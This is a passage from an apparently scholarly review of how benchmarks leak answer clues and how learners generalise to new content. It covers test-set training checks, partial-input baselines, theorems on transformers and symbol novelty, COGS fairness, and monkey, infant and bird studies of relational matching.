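These checks usually rely on separate training data, which many recent benchmarks do not have. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend using the test items themselves before release. They divide the test into five parts, train a language model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been left out once. For benchmarks about images or videos, the model sees only the text. They then subtract the same model's score without this training. The difference shows how much a system could learn from regularities in the test alone.

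On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about objects and distances in videos of rooms, this training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, a similar test with still images, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. Both benchmarks use questions built from templates, and the clues are easy to see once you look for them. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is books, the books are closer in 60 of 64 cases.

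A model that takes the test in the usual way never sees these answers, but it can learn the same regularities from similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the score with the video would probably have concluded that the model had become much better at understanding space.

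Brown and colleagues also made a shorter version of VSI-Bench by removing the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the improvement depended on which questions were removed. Clues remain, since training still raised the score without the video by 11.7 points. They did not repeat their check on the shorter version, although they warn that removing questions can create new clues.

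### Why a clean result proves little

Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI to show what partial-input baselines can miss. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral, and F meant contradiction. For other premise code words, the same three hypothesis words matched the labels in a different order, so each code word appeared equally often with every label. The code words therefore don't help a model that sees only one sentence predict the label, but a model that sees both can use them to get every label right without understanding either sentence.

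This is the exclusive-or pattern from the same-different task, but here it hides a clue. Every partial-input model also scores at chance on a well-designed same-different test, so a partial-input check cannot distinguish a task that requires the right relation from one that a system can solve with a trivial code.

Real data contain milder versions of the problem. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one such item, the premise is that a boy is smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The model saw only "camera" and the hypothesis, and correctly answered "contradiction". Several training items paired a camera with a crying child and the same label, presumably because people usually smile for photographs.

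The result of a check also depends on how capable its model is and how it is trained. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the ending that best continues a short text. Earlier researchers found that language models could often choose correctly without seeing the text, so they selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse without it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose from the endings alone, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag therefore had fewer clues that a model could use without this training, but even more that a trained model could use.

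A partial-input baseline also cannot detect a clue in the part of the input it leaves out. If Malhotra and colleagues had checked their altered photographs by removing the images, they would have found nothing wrong, because this would also have removed the telltale pixel.

Even when a check finds a clue, some systems may not use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) separates whether a clue exists from whether a system uses it, in a study of AI judges that look for errors in records of other systems' work. The researchers move one clue within a record and leave the error where it is. If the judge changes its answer, the clue must be responsible. They also measure accuracy, since a judge may depend on a clue without simply following it.

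### Answers without the question

Chandak and colleagues ran their options-only check on several widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options without the questions, using half of the test items when a benchmark had no training set.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
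| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (images also hidden) | 10% | 51% |

Designers made some of these benchmarks to improve on earlier ones. TruthfulQA v2 replaced a version in which the right answer was often the odd one out. MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten to make guessing harder, but a language model wrote the extra wrong answers. These may differ in style from the original options, which would help a trained model rule them out.

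These scores do not show that ordinary models rely on these clues. The same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was given only the options and had not been trained on them, and a model that is also given the question may not need the clues. A different classifier might also find more clues than this one did.

Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the second model's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), while multiple-choice scoring of the same model agreed poorly (0.26). But dropping the options cannot remove clues from the question itself. The numerical questions in VSI-Bench have no options, yet training on the test's text raised the score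 on them from 24.0 to 46.0.

### Answers without the image

Several audits from 2026 found that models can answer many questions about images without being given the images. In *MMGist* (2026), language models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions. *MMGist* attributes this partly to wording that makes only one option plausible and partly to questions about facts the model has already learned. Prior knowledge seems to matter more for MMMU. Brown and colleagues found that training on the test's text hardly changed a model's score, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images.

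Counts of questions answered correctly without the image can mislead. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. But if five models guess independently, at least one will be right 97% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 76% of the time on a question with four options. The paper therefore puts more weight on open-ended questions and on average accuracy. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions. A small gain does not prove that the image is unnecessary, since the models may be unable to interpret it.

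Designers now use the same check to choose their questions. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models its questions without the images and removed the questions they could answer, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. Writing questions directly for the images can also work well. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

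MMStar shows how hard it can be to tell whether such filtering has succeeded. Its designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on MMStar's 1,500 questions, with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was no higher with the image. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the no-image results among the questions and repeated the comparison 999 times. The average was 17.0%, so the observed share was only 3.2 percentage points above chance.

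This excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where a model could plausibly use prior knowledge. Even the 303 questions are not all flawed. All three models got 164 of them wrong both with and without the image, and all three answered only 26 correctly without it. One of the models gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the images were missing, so a model that answered more often might have revealed more clues.

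## Can a learner generalise to content that shares no features with its training?

Testing a learner on new objects stops it from relying on what it has memorised about the training objects. But some networks cannot apply anything they have learned to new objects, so they fail such a test however simple the relation is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued between 1998 and 2001 that many neural networks have this problem.

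### One input unit per object

Suppose a network learns the same-different task with four objects, A, B, C and D. In the simplest code, each object has its own input unit in each position. That makes eight units, and each pair switches on two of them. If the training pairs are AA, BB, AB and BA, the units for C and D stay at zero throughout training.

Training adjusts each weight, the strength of a connection between two units, in proportion to the activity of the sending unit. If that activity is always zero, the weight doesn't change. The weights from C and D therefore keep their initial random values.

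Here are the weights of a small network that has solved the training problem. It has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the answer. Each adds up the weights from the active inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network answers "different" when the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

| | Left A | Left B | Left C | Right A | Right B | Right C | Right D |
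|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

For AB, unit 1 outputs 1 + 0 = 1 and unit 2 outputs 0, so the answer is "different". For AA, the weights cancel and the answer is "same". The network also classifies BB and BA correctly. But for CC, unit 1 outputs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the answer is "different". For CD, both totals are negative, so the answer is "same". Other starting values might have produced the right answers by luck, but more training on A and B would not have changed any of the weights from C and D.

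Coding inputs by their properties solves only part of the problem. If the input units stand for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", training on red squares and blue circles adjusts the weights for all four, so the network can handle a blue square. If training included no circles, the weights for the "circle" unit would remain untrained, like those for C and D.

Marcus concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations to learn a relation such as "same". Several researchers replied in 1999 with networks that learned at least parts of his tasks, but the two sides disagreed on what counted as an abstract solution.

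### Random numbers instead of features

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accept Marcus's argument only for what they call featural codes, in which each input unit stands for one object or one interpretable property. They note that both sides of the earlier debate used such codes. Modern networks usually represent an object as a list of numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

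If each object is a list of random numbers, nearly every object activates every input unit. Training on A and B then adjusts all the weights that C will later use. A network can solve the task by subtracting one list from the other and adding up the sizes of the differences, and the same weights work for any pair of objects. If C is (0.3, −0.5) and D is (−0.2, 0.1), comparing C with itself gives 0, and comparing C with D gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

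This solution is never quite perfect. The network answers "same" when the difference between two objects' numbers falls below a threshold, so it will also answer "same" for different objects whose numbers are almost identical. Geiger and colleagues prove that no network of this type can avoid such errors entirely, unless a tie between the two answers counts as "same".

Training may not find a solution even when one exists, so four experiments on three tasks tested whether it would. The test objects were always different from the training objects.

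| Task | Network | Training examples needed for high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | One hidden layer | More than 1,000 |
| ABA sequences | Recurrent | Tens of thousands, including repeats |
| Pairs of pairs | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 |
| Pairs of pairs | Same-different network, used three times | Up to 2,000, after training on same-different |

In the same-different task, accuracy rose above chance almost immediately. The researchers also tried structuring the objects' codes beforehand. They trained a separate network to predict yes-or-no properties of each object, and this training adjusted the numbers in that object's code. This made learning faster, and ten properties helped more than three or five.

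The sequence task resembled one that Marcus had used with infants. The network trained on 380 sequences, all correct, made from 20 objects. At test it received a new object and had to produce any other object, then the first one again. A standard network picks its output from a fixed set and never learns to pick an object that was missing from training. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network output a list of numbers, and counted the object whose code was nearest to those numbers as its answer. The network mastered the training sequences long before it could continue new ones, and structured codes did not help.

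In the pairs-of-pairs task, the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, as in the match-to-sample design described earlier. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. Structured codes reduced the number of examples a network with two hidden layers needed to a little over 10,000. In the last experiment, the researchers applied a network that had learned only the same-different task three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It scored above chance without any training on the new task.

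At that stage, the network did well when the correct answer was "no" and badly when it was "yes", presumably because two matching pairs do not produce exactly the same numbers inside the network. The researchers had also arranged the three comparisons by hand, so the network did not have to discover that the task consisted of them.

These results refute the general claim that standard networks cannot learn equality. They do not show that a network can handle content unlike anything it has processed, because the new objects were encoded on the same units as the old ones, with numbers from the same range. The experiments also used exact identity, with one fixed code per object, so they did not test whether a network could match two different photographs of the same apple. And people usually learn rules like ABA from dozens or hundreds of examples, not tens of thousands.

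### Why more data does not help a fully connected network

Boix-Adserà and colleagues turn Marcus's argument into a theorem about template tasks, which are defined by patterns with placeholders. It concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and these networks have a separate input unit for each symbol at each position.

The proof uses a symmetry. Before training, the weights from "right C" and "right D" are random draws from the same distribution, so swapping them gives a network that was just as likely to occur. Training on A and B does not affect either set of weights, which means the swapped network is still just as likely. Its output for CC is the original network's output for CD. Averaged over the random starting values, the outputs for CC and CD must therefore be equal.

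If "same" is +1 and "different" is −1, an average output of 0 is off by 1 in each case, and any other average is further from one of the two. The expected squared error is therefore at least 1 on CC or on CD, which is no better than always answering 0. This holds for the standard training methods, however many examples the network sees and however many layers it has.

The swap renames a symbol in one position only. Renaming C as D only on the right turns CC into CD and reverses the answer, whereas renaming it in both positions turns CC into DD and leaves the answer unchanged. In a fully connected network with this code, nothing marks "left C" and "right C" as the same symbol.

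The equality experiments also used fully connected networks, but their results are consistent with the theorem. With random codes, the same ten numbers represent C on the left and on the right, and they enter the network through units that training has already adjusted.

### What a transformer can use

A transformer gives each symbol the same embedding wherever it appears. Its attention heads then compare the positions in a string and combine their contents according to the results. The two positions match in AA and CC but not in AB and CD. This pattern of matches depends on the template, not the symbols, so it is available even for symbols that never appeared in training.

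Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to use this pattern. They analyse a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final weights. Its output for a new string depends on how similar the string is to each training string. A fully connected network measures similarity by the number of positions that hold the same symbol. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any string of As and Bs, so the network cannot distinguish them. In the transformer, repeated symbols also affect similarity. CC is then as similar to most of the training strings as the other matching pairs are, so the transformer's output for CC is close to the average label of those pairs.

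The theorem applies when the answer is a number and no string fits two templates. For any string that fits one of the templates, including strings of unseen symbols, it gives this bound:

|output − correct answer| ≤ C√(log(1/δ) / n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where c is another constant, so a smaller δ makes the bound more certain but looser.

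The first term comes from possible noise in the training labels, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on ρ, the diversity of the symbols. ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all templates, that any one symbol fills one of the template's placeholders. If a same-different task draws two different symbols from k equally likely ones, each symbol has a probability of 2/k, so ρ is k/2. √(1/ρ) is then about 0.32 with 20 symbols and about 0.03 with 2,000.

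More examples made from the same 20 symbols would therefore reduce the first term but not the second. To test whether a transformer can learn a relation, a designer has to vary the content of the training items as well as increase their number. The bound guarantees little in the extreme test by Webb, Sinha and Cohen, in which networks saw only two characters in training.

The theorem does not say how many examples are enough, because it gives no value for C. In the experiments, ordinary transformers did generalise to new variable names in short programs, but they needed a surprisingly large number of examples for such a simple task. (The researchers drew n examples from a stock of n symbols, so both terms changed together and the results cannot show which mattered more.)

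The proposed remedy adds one trainable number to each attention head, which makes the head respond more directly to whether two positions hold the same symbol. On several template tasks, this reduced the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten.

### Copying a symbol that never appeared in training

Recognising that two symbols match is different from producing a symbol as an answer. In the simplest copying task, the training items are "A gives A", "B gives B" and "C gives C", and the test is "D". Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that an attention-only transformer makes no progress on D at the start of training, in the limit where the vectors that represent its symbols become very long.

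Each training item changes the weights in a direction set by the code for its symbol. If the codes are long lists of random numbers, any two are almost at right angles. Their typical overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical, is about 0.1 for lists of 100 numbers and 0.01 for lists of 10,000. Training the network to copy A, B and C therefore has almost no effect on how it handles D. A larger network does worse here because its codes are longer and so overlap less.

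The proof covers only the beginning of training, but trained transformers also got worse at copying unseen symbols in the experiments as the codes grew longer. The remedy is again one trainable number per head, which controls how much of a symbol's code the head passes on unchanged. Increasing this number improves the copying of D as much as the copying of A, B and C, because it applies to every symbol.

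The researchers added both numbers to each head of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. They then trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Ordinary training may produce something similar, since some heads in the standard pretrained GPT-2 already show the pattern that the added numbers encourage.

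### When is a test of generalisation fair?

A network can also fail a test because the training items fit more than one rule, as in the ambiguous tasks of Warstadt and colleagues. For example, the training pairs AA, BB, AB and BA fit both "a pair is the same if its symbols match" and "a pair is the same if it is AA or BB".

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, propose a formal standard of fairness for tasks that a learner can solve in steps, such as evaluating the inner part of a formula before the whole. They define a simple baseline learner that knows what the steps are and memorises the result of each step for every input it sees. A training set is fair if this learner can then solve the whole task perfectly, which it can whenever the training set covers every possible input to every step.

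Their smallest example uses formulas of the form "if P, then not Q" and "if P, then Q", where P and Q are each true or false. An "if" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. There are eight such formulas, and four are enough for training:

| Training formula | Value of the second part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then false | False | False |
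| If true, then not false | True | True |
| If false, then not true | False | True |
| If false, then true | True | True |

One test formula is "if true, then not true". The baseline learner has seen that "not true" is false and that "if true, then false" is false, so it can combine the two. Without the third training formula, it would have seen "not" applied only to "false" and could not tell whether "not" reverses a value or always gives "true".

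Geiger and colleagues applied the standard to pairs of artificial sentences with the same three labels as SNLI: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The grammar allows more than 10²⁶ pairs. They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 pairs and gave the networks the correct answers for the intermediate steps, because the baseline learner receives those too.

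The baseline learner scored 100%. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, although one, a recurrent network, had reached 98% on its training pairs. Two networks designed to compare the sentences piece by piece scored 80% and 90%. Geiger and colleagues attribute the low scores to the standard designs, most of which compress each sentence separately before comparing them. Doubling the length of the word codes made almost no difference. These were small networks from 2019, and none was a transformer.

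A fair test can still contain a clue to the answers. Geiger and colleagues mention that in their data, the two sentences of a contradiction always contain an odd number of negative words in total, while those of an entailment always contain an even number. The three answers are equally common, so a system that only counted negative words could get every entailment and contradiction right and score 67%. The four standard networks scored below 67%, but the two specialised networks scored above it, so counting alone cannot explain the specialised networks' scores.

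Taken strictly, the standard would also rule out same-different tests with new symbols, because the baseline learner has no entry for CC if C was not in its training data. The equality experiments, which have the same first author, would therefore be unfair. Such a test is fair only if we assume that the answer does not depend on what the symbols are, and no amount of training on A and B can prove that assumption.

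### Two tasks from COGS

The same issue arises with COGS, a 2020 benchmark in which a model translates simple English sentences into logical formulas. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compares two COGS tasks that look equally reasonable but produce very different results.

In the names task, some names, such as Paula, appear in training only as single words paired with their formulas, while other names also appear as subjects and objects of sentences. The test puts Paula in those positions. In the phrases task, phrases such as "on the table" describe only objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The test uses them to describe subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

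A small transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the names task and 0% on the phrases task. In ReCOGS, a revised version of the benchmark with simpler formulas, it scored 92% and 1%. It had learned the translation itself, since it scored 99% on ordinary held-out sentences in the original version and 95% in ReCOGS.

Jabbar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Paula's formula has the same form as the formulas of other names, and those names appear in every position that the test uses, so the model only has to infer that Paula is a name. But no training example shows a phrase describing a subject, so the data are equally consistent with a rule against it. Natural languages do have such rules. English, for example, allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

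They tested this explanation by changing the ReCOGS training data:

| Change to the training data | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula's formula has the form of a verb's | Paula as subject | 92% | 3% |
| Paula's formula has the form of a verb's | Paula as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name appears as a subject | Paula as subject | 92% | 22% |
| No name appears as a subject | Paula as object | 81% | 40% |
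| Phrases with "beside" also describe subjects | Phrases describing subjects | 4% | 87% |

Removing either source of evidence made the easy task hard. The hard task became fairly easy with a little added evidence, even though the training phrases with "in" and "on" still described only objects.

T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, scored 76% on the phrases task after training on ReCOGS. Its pretraining text almost certainly included such phrases in sentence subjects, but not the formulas, because T5 came out a year before COGS. Jabbar and colleagues therefore recommend pretrained models for these tests. Pretraining makes the comparison with people more realistic, but it also makes the phrases less new to the model.

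### Do people need the missing evidence?

People seem able to generalise in the way the phrases task requires. In a 2024 experiment, Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults an artificial language in which adjectives described only grammatical objects during training. The adults then used them with subjects significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues object that the participants already knew English, where adjectives describe both. Kim and Smolensky had anticipated this objection with a second experiment, which was meant to test a meaning that English does not express in that way, but Jabbar and colleagues doubt that the participants' sentences had that meaning.

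In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reject the conclusion that the phrases task is ill-posed. They point out that the condition in the 2019 definition is stated as sufficient for fairness, but presented in the surrounding text as a minimum requirement. A learner might therefore succeed even when the condition is not met. People understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have probably never seen before, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of a model.

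Their experiment tests what kind of evidence a model needs. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had found that accuracy on the phrases task rose from 0% to 24.7% when the training data also contained descriptions such as "a man painting the spaceship". They suggested that the model had learned misleading patterns of word order and variable numbering in the formulas from the original data. If so, adding the new descriptions only to subjects should help just as much.

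When Moisio and colleagues added modifiers such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects in the training data, accuracy averaged 32.0%, although it varied greatly between runs. When they added them only to subjects, it was 0.2%. Their explanation is that the model has to discover that "a cat", "a cat on a mat" and "a man painting the spaceship" are all noun phrases and can replace one another, which is easier when several kinds of noun phrase appear in both positions. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds did not help: in their own version of the data, accuracy was 2.1% before and 1.7% after.

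This weakens the strict standard, because a model can make some progress without seeing the tested phrases, or anything with the same kind of formula, in the new position. But it also supports Jabbar and colleagues' narrower complaint that the original COGS data provided too little evidence. Both sides find that the content of the training items matters a great deal, much as the transformer theorem requires varied symbols as well as many examples.

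COGS has two other tasks that require new sentence structures. Moisio and colleagues consider them practically impossible for models trained from scratch, because the correct formulas contain variable names that never appear in training. Scores on these tasks therefore measure whether a model can produce symbols it has never seen, rather than its grammatical ability.

Jabbar and colleagues suggest that designers write down in advance at least one route from the training data to the correct answers. For a same-different test with new symbols, the route would include the assumption that the symbols' names do not matter and a way for the network to detect that two positions hold the same symbol.

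## How have animal and infant studies dealt with surface clues?

Psychologists tested learners on new objects long before machine-learning researchers did, and for much the same reason. An animal that has learned which of two objects hides the food may have learned nothing that applies to other objects. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published a method that addressed this problem by repeatedly changing the objects.

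### Harlow's learning sets

Harlow gave monkeys 344 separate problems. In each one, a monkey saw two objects and had a few trials to learn which one covered food. The next problem used a different pair. The objects' looks did not help the monkey choose in a new problem, because a colour or shape that went with food in one problem might not go with it in the next.

On the first trial of a problem, the monkey could only guess. From the second trial on, it could be right every time by staying with the object it had chosen if there was food under it and switching if there was not. The right choice is another exclusive-or, of which object the monkey tried first and whether it found food.

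The monkeys learned to do this gradually, choosing correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on more than 90% in the last 112 (Medin, 1972, *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*). Harlow called the ability a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*).

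Harlow also checked the monkeys' errors for signs that they were following surface clues. If the food is under the left-hand object on the first trial, the monkey cannot tell whether the object or the left side earned the reward. He therefore compared errors on the trial when the correct object first changed sides with errors on similar trials when it had not moved. Other errors came from sticking with a favourite object, preferring one side, or trying the other object after a success.

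An object's newness can itself be a clue. In a 1963 experiment that Medin describes, Harlow and two colleagues left some objects in monkeys' home cages before testing. These familiar objects were always right for one group and always wrong for another, and both groups beat chance on the first trial of problems that paired a familiar object with a new one. A third group, for which the familiar objects were right or wrong arbitrarily, did no better on first trials than monkeys that had never seen any of the objects. A designer who mixes old and new content within an item therefore has to balance novelty as well as colour and position.

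The number of different objects used in training may matter less than one would expect. In one study, 2,000 trials on six fixed problems gave monkeys almost no advantage when they moved on to ordinary learning-set training. In another, five monkeys practised with only four objects, but in every pairing and with each object of a pair taking its turn as the correct one, so remembering that a particular object was correct would not have helped. These monkeys did very well on new objects straight away. However, a later comparison found that monkeys trained on more varied problems did better on new ones.

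Even a score above 90% does not establish what a monkey has learned. Medin argued that monkeys could improve without abstraction, by generalising feedback from expected rewards across problems. Learning sets rule out explanations based on how particular objects look, but choosing the object that was just rewarded is also a fairly simple rule.

### ABA and ABB

Marcus, who doubted that standard networks could extend a relation to new symbols, also tested whether infants could. In a 1999 study, he and three colleagues played seven-month-olds about two minutes of artificial speech made of three-syllable sentences. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard test sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Half followed the familiar pattern and half the other one.

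A light flashed beside the loudspeaker while each test sentence repeated, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked towards it. Infants who had learned the pattern should look longer when a sentence broke it. Knowing only which syllables tend to follow which would not help an infant detect the break, because all the test syllables were new.

The test syllables were new, but their sounds overlapped with the old ones. In "ga ti ga", the consonants are voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), unvoiced and voiced. "Wo fe wo" has the same sequence and "wo fe fe" does not, so an infant could have recognised the voicing sequence. In the second experiment, all the training consonants were voiced, and the test sentences, such as "ba po ba", mixed voiced and unvoiced ones, so training contained no information about how voiced and unvoiced consonants alternate.

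Infants could still tell ABB from ABA by listening for a doubled syllable, which only ABB contains. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one.

| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New syllables | ABA, ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2. Sound features controlled | ABA, ABB | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
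| 3. Both patterns have a repetition | AAB, ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules with placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They acknowledged in a note that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could still tell AAB from ABB, because only ABB ends in a repetition. That infant would have detected sameness without learning the whole pattern.

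Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *You cannot find what you are not looking for*, suggest a less abstract explanation. An infant might remember one pair of identical things, such as two cups, and recognise other repetitions by lining them up with that pair. The infant could then recognise repetition in new syllables without any general idea of "same". The controls in the three experiments could not rule out this strategy, because it uses the relation among the syllables rather than their features.

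### Does the infant result hold up?

More seriously, large replications have not found the effect. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ABA and ABB test in four laboratories, using the original recordings and 96 infants. The infants looked equally long at both kinds of sentence.

*ManyBabies 3*, a looser replication, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. It found no significant difference in looking times, and a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, strongly favoured no effect. The results did not differ significantly by age, method or whether the infants heard one language or several. Of the 31 samples, 30 showed no evidence of rule learning. The *Brief Report* on 86 of these infants, who took the test twice about six months apart, also found no evidence of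 rule learning.

In the years between, dozens of studies had reported successful replications and extensions, though their results varied. In one set of experiments, infants learned such patterns from speech, but learned them from tones, instrument sounds or animal noises only if they had heard the pattern in speech first.

I would no longer cite the 1999 study as good evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules, because the effect itself is in doubt, and controls for surface clues only help to interpret an effect that exists. A null result with this method doesn't prove that infants can't learn such rules, since an infant might notice a pattern and have no preference for hearing it broken.

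### Matching one relation to another

Relational match-to-sample, which David Premack introduced in 1983, is the task described earlier in which the pair AA goes with BB and not with CD. Ordinary matching, in which A goes with A and not with B, is much easier, and both honeybees and ten-month-old infants learn it. Kroupin and Carey, in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, explain how an animal could do ordinary matching without any concept of sameness, by storing the sample and then looking for it. This procedure fails in relational matching unless the animal stores the relation itself.

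Most animals fail the relational version even after tens of thousands of rewarded trials. Researchers therefore tried to make the relation more obvious by using arrays of 16 items, either all identical or all different. Animals that had persistently failed with pairs did well with these arrays.

### The entropy confound

The larger arrays had introduced a new clue, the amount of variety. Sixteen different items look more varied than sixteen identical ones, so an animal could match arrays by variety without judging whether any two items were the same.

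Entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits used earlier, can express this variety. Here it measures the uncertainty about which kind of item a random pick from the array will be. The entropy is 0 bits for 16 identical items, 1 bit for a pair of different items, and log₂ 16, or 4 bits, for 16 different items.

Two tests could separate these explanations. Suppose the sample is a pair of different items and the choices are 16 identical items and 16 different ones. An animal that matches relations should choose the different items. An animal that matches variety should choose the identical ones, because the pair's entropy of 1 bit is closer to their 0 bits than to the 4 bits of the different items. The second test uses an array with 15 identical items and one odd one. Its entropy is only 0.34 bits, so an animal that follows variety should treat it much like a uniform array, even though its items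 are not all the same.

In experiments with pigeons and baboons, Edward Wasserman and his colleagues varied the arrays, including the number of items in them. According to Kroupin and Carey's summary, the animals' choices followed the degree of variety in the arrays. Success with 16 items is therefore not evidence for or against an animal's ability to match "same" to "same".

The clue remains when the displays go back to pairs. AA still has 0 bits and AB still has 1, so an animal can use variety to choose correctly on every trial. The clue presumably helps less because a 1-bit difference is harder to see than a 4-bit one. With pairs alone, "no variety" and "same" describe the same displays, so only arrays of other sizes or mixtures can show which one an animal is using.

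### Animals that do match pairs

A few animals have passed the task with pairs. In one experiment, 6 of 29 baboons scored above chance after 17,000 to 30,000 trials. Many animals trained this way fall back to chance when the objects change, which suggests that they had memorised the answers to particular displays. A small minority do transfer to entirely new displays. Chimpanzees have also passed after learning plastic tokens or other symbols for "same" and "different".

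Two crows and two parrots did better with much less relational training. They first learned to match single cards by colour, shape and number, and then by size. In three of every four trials in the relational test, the correct choice also contained the sample's own objects, such as AA with AA. The fourth was a true relational trial, such as DD with EE, and the bird received no feedback on its choice. In the first session, the crows were right on 83% of the true relational trials and the parrots on 72%, about as often as on the easier trials. Nobody seems to have tested these species without the training, so it is unclear which part of it mattered.

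### What failure means in children

Children usually fail relational matching until they are about five. Younger children may be unable to represent or compare the relations, or they may be able to but assume the game is about something else, such as finding two cards with pointy shapes. Using new objects prevents exact feature matches, but a child can still choose a card that shares some features.

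Kroupin and Carey tested this with four groups of 24 four-year-olds. One group went straight to eight relational trials, each with new shapes. The other three groups first had eight trials of a simpler game, in which they matched cards by the number of shapes (one or three), by size (big or small) or by identity. They received an explanation whenever they made a mistake. None of these games required children to match one pair with another, and no group received feedback on the relational trials.

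| Training | Relational matches | Children with at least 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1 of 24 |
| Number | 64% | 7 of 24 |
| Size | 66% | 5 of 24 |
| Identity | 54% | 2 of 24 |

The untrained group's score was significantly below 50%, mostly because of one set of cards. Kroupin and Carey therefore compared the trained groups with chance as well as with the untrained group. Number and size training led to scores above chance, but identity training did not.

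They argue that eight trials are far too few to give a child a new concept or a better working memory. If practice at matching had created the concept of "same", identity training should have worked at least as well. The training more probably changed what the children expected to be relevant. In the identity game, 21 of 24 children played perfectly without correction, so it only confirmed their habit of matching by appearance. In the number and size games, most children had to be told that the match was based on something other than appearance.

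Number training has a possible confound, because the three shapes on a card were always identical and the game may have drawn attention to repetition. Repetition can't explain the effect of size training, where each card had only one shape.

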